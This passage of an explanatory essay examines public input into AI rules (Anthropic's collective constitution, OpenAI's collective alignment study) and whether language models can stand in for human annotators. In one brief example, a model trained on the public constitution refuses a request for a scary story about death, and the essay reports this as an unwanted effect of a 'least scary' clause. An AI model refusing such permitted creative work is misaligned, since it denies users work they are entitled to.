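A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US population on age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. Two screening questions were used to limit the sample to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, confused and off-topic contributions were more common. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58 per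 cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than reading and talking about generative AI, so the sample leaves out people who take little interest in AI.

Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers started the process with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements, which left 275.

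Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. The cut-off was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 per cent support in both groups. A statement with 99 per cent support in one group and 70 per cent in the other would score 0.693 and fail, even if the first group were much larger.

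This rule protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it also excludes contested questions, where a representative sample matters most. The groups disagreed over whether AI should prioritize the common good or individual rights, so the constitution contains neither principle.

Chance also affected which statements passed. The 275 surviving statements would have averaged only about 139 votes each even if they had received every vote cast. If half of those votes came from each group, the margin of error at 85 per cent support would be about 8 points per group.

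The researchers chose the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's, because they worried that a very different constitution might not work well in training. Three people independently merged similar statements and resolved disagreements by consensus. Ten statements about objectivity, for example, became four. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a shorter account of the project, the team says that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is unsure it made the right choice. Anthropic's own constitution still contained repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

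Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction to the AI judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half the ideas in the resulting 75 clauses also appear in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version puts more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

### How the trained models compared

Huang and colleagues trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in their constitutions.

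| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, which work like chess ratings. Paid US raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A lead of 22 means raters would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution as less harmful about 53 per cent of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, though Anthropic calls the difference small.

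The models might have differed more if the training prompts had suited the public's clauses better. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models and later said this was probably a mistake.

On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give opinions, in line with its clauses on impartiality. People may want a chatbot that stays out of politics rather than one that shares their views, so similarity to public opinion is a poor test of whether a model follows the public's wishes.

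### From single answers to rules

OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, using people's judgements of answers to revise the rules it had already written in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated and proposed criteria for a good answer.

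OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants did not review the Model Spec, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure their support for it. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

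OpenAI tried two methods for turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the other, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed subtler concerns, such as how to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method can handle far more data.

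According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's study, one revision clarified that the model may write political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have allowed more. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, but the company considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI already intended to allow, but the company wanted more research and safeguards first. Two months later, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica.

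In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released the criteria from the same study as a dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Participants rated six suggested criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. Many of them conflict. For example, one criterion is to give arguments on both sides and another is to take a clear, one-sided stance when answering whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. These are easier to apply, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that they often reflect the dominant views in the pool.

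### Influence and time to reflect

If training uses each of the 75 clauses equally often, the AI judge applies each one in about 1.3 per cent of its comparisons, compared with about 0.03 per cent decided by the average annotator in Community Alignment. These figures exaggerate the difference in influence between a voter and an annotator, because one voter rarely determines whether a clause is included. But participants on Polis could also propose new rules for others to vote on.

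Judging single answers also leaves few raters for each prompt. According to HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, OpenAI's released data contains 18,384 evaluations by 1,012 people on 1,078 prompts. That is about 17 people per prompt, which gives a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. If 300 randomly chosen people each voted on all 75 clauses, they would cast 22,500 votes, and the margin of error for each clause would be about 6 points.

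When people propose criteria for individual prompts, one person can have a large influence. The scoring method for CoVal's full dataset weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average of 5, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. No other participant saw the one-person criterion, so nobody could object to it.

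With a short list of rules, people have more time to discuss each one, and rational ignorance may be less of a problem when each vote concerns a rule rather than a single answer. Neither project tested this. Polis participants voted on statements without deliberating together, and Huang and colleagues think that discussion and examples of model behaviour would have improved the results.

OpenAI's participants may have thought harder about each item, since they had to explain their rankings. But they judged each case in isolation, so they could support erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI says future studies need to provide more context and more time to deliberate.

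### What happens when a model applies the rules?

Some of the public's clauses give a model very little guidance. One favours the response with "the most good qualities" and another the response that is "most acceptable". Clauses can also conflict, as one favours going along with questions "without filter" while several others discourage harmful content. The constitution does not say which clause takes priority, so Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts.

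More detailed rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives specific instructions because broad goals such as being helpful and avoiding harm can conflict. But OpenAI says that different readings of even its instruction to fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could lead to different rankings. If written principles replace annotators, the model and the people who train it therefore decide how to interpret them.

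Judgements of single answers leave the opposite gap. They settle particular cases, but the reward model has to infer the general aim.

Models also fail to follow their developers' rules consistently. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average, 84 per cent adherence to Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, with lower scores on matters such as avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time on its own tests in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but says a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules.

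Even when a model follows a rule, people may not like the result. When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. They link the refusal to a clause that favours the "least scary" response. A person could reasonably want a chatbot not to be scary in general and still expect a horror story on request. Changing "not scary" to "least scary" may have made this worse, because the new wording favours the milder answer even when neither answer is too scary.

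Hitzig and colleagues ran the closest test of whether people endorse the results. They had 982 people, about 70 per cent of them from the original study, rank three answers to each prompt they saw. One was the answer that the original participants had ranked highest, and the other two were rewrites of it. One rewrite drew on the participants' criteria, and the other aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The higher-scoring answer also had the better average ranking across the group in about 75 per cent of pairs. Individual results were similar for newcomers and for people who had helped to write the criteria.

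This was a hard test because all three answers were versions of the same text. It still shows that approved criteria only roughly predict which answers a particular person will like. Part of the gap reflects disagreement between people, which no single set of rules can remove.

A possible compromise is to ask people about principles through concrete cases. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded trial in which 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, considered divisive situations, such as a user asking for advice about abortion. The organisers used the responses to map the values a model should follow.

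OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which needs case law because its authors cannot foresee every case. A developer could extend this idea to public input by asking a panel to approve a rule and then judge the answers it produces in a sample of hard cases. If the panel disliked the answers, the developer would revise the rule's wording and ask again.

### Can developers ignore the answers?

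Critics can fairly say that the organisers kept control throughout. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose the example statements, the moderation policy, the cut-off and the final wording. They used the public constitution to train a research model, whereas Claude at the time relied on principles that Anthropic's employees curated. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers for its study, and its staff approve every change to the Model Spec.

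OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt a proposal that would change a higher-authority rule. Users can override many of the Model Spec's lower-level defaults, but not its highest-level rules. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that nobody can avoid, even though it has the strongest claim to a say in those. Many of these rules are meant to prevent serious harm, which gives OpenAI some reason to rely on experts, but does not justify excluding the public from decisions about values.

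The organisers concede much of this criticism. Huang and colleagues published their data and listed their subjective choices. They do not claim that their participants represent the will of the US public, and they warn that the method does not give the public a say in how a company is run. OpenAI also released its data and acknowledges that a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy. It adds that its proposals may not match what participants meant, because it never checked the final versions with them.

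OpenAI defends its internal review mainly by arguing that people who judge individual prompts cannot see wider risks. This is a good reason for caution about tailored political content, because one persuasive message may be harmless while millions of them could distort an election. But a company could use the same argument to reject almost any result it disliked. Publishing the data lets outsiders notice when a company departs from the public's wishes, but does not oblige the company to follow them. A stronger commitment would be to announce in advance which rules a panel will decide and on what grounds the company may overrule the panel.

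## Can language models stand in for missing annotators?

Language models can sometimes estimate a group's average opinion about as well as a handful of its members could. They are much worse at estimating individual members' opinions, and telling a model to answer as a member of a minority can make its answers less like that minority's. Even with perfect predictions, the developer would only learn what people think, without giving those people a say.

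### Answering as somebody else

Suppose a pool of 300 annotators contains only three members of a small group. The developer could prompt a model to judge answers as a member of that group would, and add its judgements to the dataset. The model would be imitating a particular kind of person, which it does not do in ordinary AI feedback.

The simplest method is demographic prompting, which gives the model a one- or two-line description of a person (for example, a White person aged 35 to 39) and asks for that person's judgement. A longer profile might add the person's values or past survey answers. A developer can also skip the role-play and ask the model what percentage of a group would object to an answer.

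*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with AI. Most cited speed as an expected benefit, and half cited lower costs. Half also cited more diverse data, and six cited sparing people unpleasant work, such as provoking a model into writing harmful content.

### Whom a demographic profile helps

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 openly available models on texts that 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. They ran each model with and without a profile listing one or two of an annotator's traits (gender, age, race and education). They compared the model's probability distribution over the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings from people who fitted the profile. A score of 1 means the two distributions match, and 0 means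 they are at opposite ends of the scale.

Eleven of these were base models, trained only to predict text. Profiles improved the match for ten of them, and improved the average match with every group. The other twelve had further training to follow instructions. For these, profiles improved the average match with White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or no more than a high-school education. They worsened it with Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest average loss was 0.033, for Black annotators, equivalent to moving 13 per cent of the answers one step further from theirs. On offensiveness alone, the loss for Black annotators was 0.074.

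The table gives the offensiveness results for instruction-trained models, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Group's average rating, compared with all annotators | Change in the models' rating when given the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |

The profiles exaggerated the difference for Black annotators and introduced a difference for women that barely exists in the human ratings. However, the offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, and *Who and What?* found that differences for Black annotators in that dataset could be due to chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the profiles moved the models away from the recorded ratings than that they exaggerated a real difference.

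Switching to base models would not solve the problem. Without a profile, instruction-trained models scored 0.077 higher than base models, and adding a profile raised the base models' score by only 0.014.

Even without profiles, the models matched White annotators best. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-trained ones, but part of this gap arose because the data contained more White annotators. For example, a model might correctly predict that members of a group are equally likely to choose each of the five ratings. It scores 1 if five members rate the text and each chooses a different rating, but 0.6 on average if only one member rates it.

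To correct for unequal numbers of annotators across groups, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and averaged the results over 20 draws. The gaps for base models shrank substantially and a few reversed, so most of the original gap came from those unequal numbers. The gaps for instruction-trained models also shrank, but the racial gap remained in every model.

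This correction applies to the gaps measured without profiles. Unequal numbers are less likely to explain the harm from adding a profile, because that comparison uses the same human ratings with and without the profile. When the researchers resampled the annotators and models, the estimated loss for Black annotators stayed between 0.020 and 0.048.

Results also depend on the prompt's wording. When the prompt was written as an interview in which the model described its own background, profiles made instruction-trained models worse on average for all sixteen groups. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), two of the five models tested were further from people's opinions than a random baseline.

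### Longer profiles

Giving a model more detail about a person improves its predictions, but not by much. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a long-running Dutch survey to test whether models could predict 500 people's later answers. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 48 per cent of the time with no information about the person, 51 per cent with 34 background characteristics, and 53 per cent when it was also given relevant earlier answers.

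Profiles did more to improve the overall spread of answers. The distance between the predicted and real distributions fell from 0.53 to 0.31, where 0 is a perfect match. Accuracy was similar across genders, age groups and types of household, but lower for people whose answers were unusual, so comparing accuracy between demographic groups can miss errors about people with rare opinions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual, since the model may just be predicting typical answers.

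*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports better results for simulations built from people's answers to about 500 questions. The simulations predicted people's answers correctly about 72 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent as often as people repeated their own answers. This method can't replace people whom nobody has reached, because someone has to recruit each person to answer the questions, but it might reduce the number of judgements each annotator has to make.

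### Real and simulated PRISM participants

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk to four chatbots and rank them. They then repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o simulating each person, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots after reading the person's conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

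| | Real people | Simulation reading their conversations | Simulation holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the person's favourite chatbot | 69% (compared with their own ratings) | 40% | 32% |
| Ranked the first-listed chatbot best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranked the last-listed chatbot best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

Random choices would produce 25 per cent in every cell, so the simulations did better than chance at finding a person's favourite, but far worse than that person's own ratings did. The researchers randomised the order, which stops the position bias from favouring one chatbot overall, but many individual choices still reflect position more than preference.

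The overall rankings were much closer. Simulated and real people's scores for the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 or higher, although the simulation given real conversations swapped the top two. With only four chatbots, this is weak evidence that simulations would rank other models correctly. Answer length may explain much of the agreement, since the two most popular chatbots wrote the longest answers and real and simulated people favoured length to a similar degree.

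Real people raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent news in their conversations, while simulated users tended to discuss general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Simulated users resembled one another more than real users did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. Their writing was also more polished, and they tended to flatter the chatbot more. A developer that used simulated users to write its prompts would lose many of the contested subjects for which a representative pool matters most.

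GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their way of simulating people as relatively naive. Newer models and methods may do better.

### The largest group and the worst match

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models with people who had rated how offensive online comments were. They used three numbers to summarise how far each person's ratings departed from a model's predictions. They summarised the model in the same way, using cases where its rating matched no annotator's, then counted how many members of each group were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model.

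Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group, with 169 members, but only about 21 or 22 per cent of them were in that quarter, the lowest share of the ten groups compared. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, about 29 per cent. These figures come from summarising the models' behaviour on three other datasets. When the researchers used the offensiveness dataset itself, the men from sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest share for only two of the four models.

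The difference is also small. If the group were as similar to the models as everyone else, its expected share would be 25 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Lai and colleagues found that the similarity scores as a whole differed significantly from shuffled ones, but this does not show that this group is the worst match.

They conclude that recruiting more annotators won't by itself align models with every group. Their study doesn't test this, because none of the models was trained on these annotators' ratings, including those from the 169 men. A proper test would involve training otherwise identical models on pools with different numbers of people from the group, then comparing how often each model agrees with that group. The study does suggest that existing models may match even an easily recruited group poorly, which is a reason to use its members' own judgements.

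### How many people is a model worth?

The best case for simulation comes from asking models about groups instead of individuals. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had already judged the comments. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's yes-or-no answers. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about the percentage, even when that person belonged to the group.

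This is possible because one person's answer says little about a divided group. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, a model's estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the average of k members' answers if

bias² + variance of the model's estimates < p(1 − p)/k.

When a group is evenly divided, the average of four members' answers is typically off from the whole group's average by 25 percentage points, so a model can be as accurate as that four-person average and still be badly wrong.

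The models made larger errors for more narrowly defined groups and, generally, for less common racial groups. People were also better than most of the models at judging which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Reasoning before answering sometimes made the models' estimates worse, because the models then applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

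In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) estimate that GPT-4o's simulated answers to US opinion questions are worth about as much as answers from 58 people, the most among eight models. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. For simulating pupils' answers to mathematics questions, no model was worth more than about 20 people.

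Generating more simulated answers, like recruiting more volunteers, reduces random error but not bias. Huang and colleagues test how far a simulation can be trusted by comparing it with real answers to similar questions, but a developer that can't recruit a group may have no real answers from that group.

A model's estimate is most useful when the developer has almost no human data. If the developer already has answers from 30 real members of a group, adding an estimate as informative as four people's answers would reduce the typical error by only about 6 per cent, even with perfect weighting.

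### Predicting people and consulting them

Accuracy is a good reason to use a simulation as evidence. When a developer wants to know what share of a community would find an answer offensive, nobody's rights depend on whether the number comes from a survey or a model, so the developer can reasonably use a model's estimate if it has proved reliable on similar questions.

Even if a language model accurately predicts a group's judgements, that does not justify replacing the group's say. Perfect predictions of elections would not be a good reason to cancel them, because voters can change their minds, withhold their support or remove a government. On the authority model of annotation, judgements similarly count because of who makes them, and no one in the group makes a simulated judgement.

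A research participant can refuse to take part, complain about the project or report it to the press. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with a model gives some of these powers to the developer and eliminates others. Better models would not solve this problem, so developers should still ask communities whether they want to take part.

*Habermolt* (2026) objects that the people being simulated usually cannot see or correct what a model says for them. It proposes agents that each speak for one person, who supplies the views and can inspect and correct the result. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that communities should help design a simulation and interpret its results, not just comment on the finished output. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) also argues against letting simulated participants stand in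 for the public in policy decisions.

Ordinary annotators have little power, so replacing them with language models takes much less power away from people than replacing voters would. But a company that simulates its annotators should not claim that the public took part.

### When recruitment is impossible or costly

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that simulation should be compared with the realistic alternative, which may be no consultation at all or one that commercial or political interests can hijack. For a developer, the alternative is often a guess by its own staff. If a chatbot starts giving an answer that may insult a small religious group, the developer may need to act within hours, before it could recruit enough members to ask. A model's estimate could then be better than nothing, and it could also spare people from reading large amounts of abuse directed at them.

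The argument is weaker when recruitment is merely expensive. Thirty people making 40 judgements each would cost $12,000 at $10 per judgement, plus the cost of finding them. That is small next to the $500,000 that Lambert gives as an example of a smaller data contract.

Models also tend to be least reliable for small groups, so it is safer to use a simulation to find possible problems than to rule them out. A developer could ask a model which answers might offend the group, then show those answers, along with some the model rated harmless, to the few members the developer can reach. If the developer adds simulated judgements to the dataset, it should label them so that others can remove them once real annotators are available.
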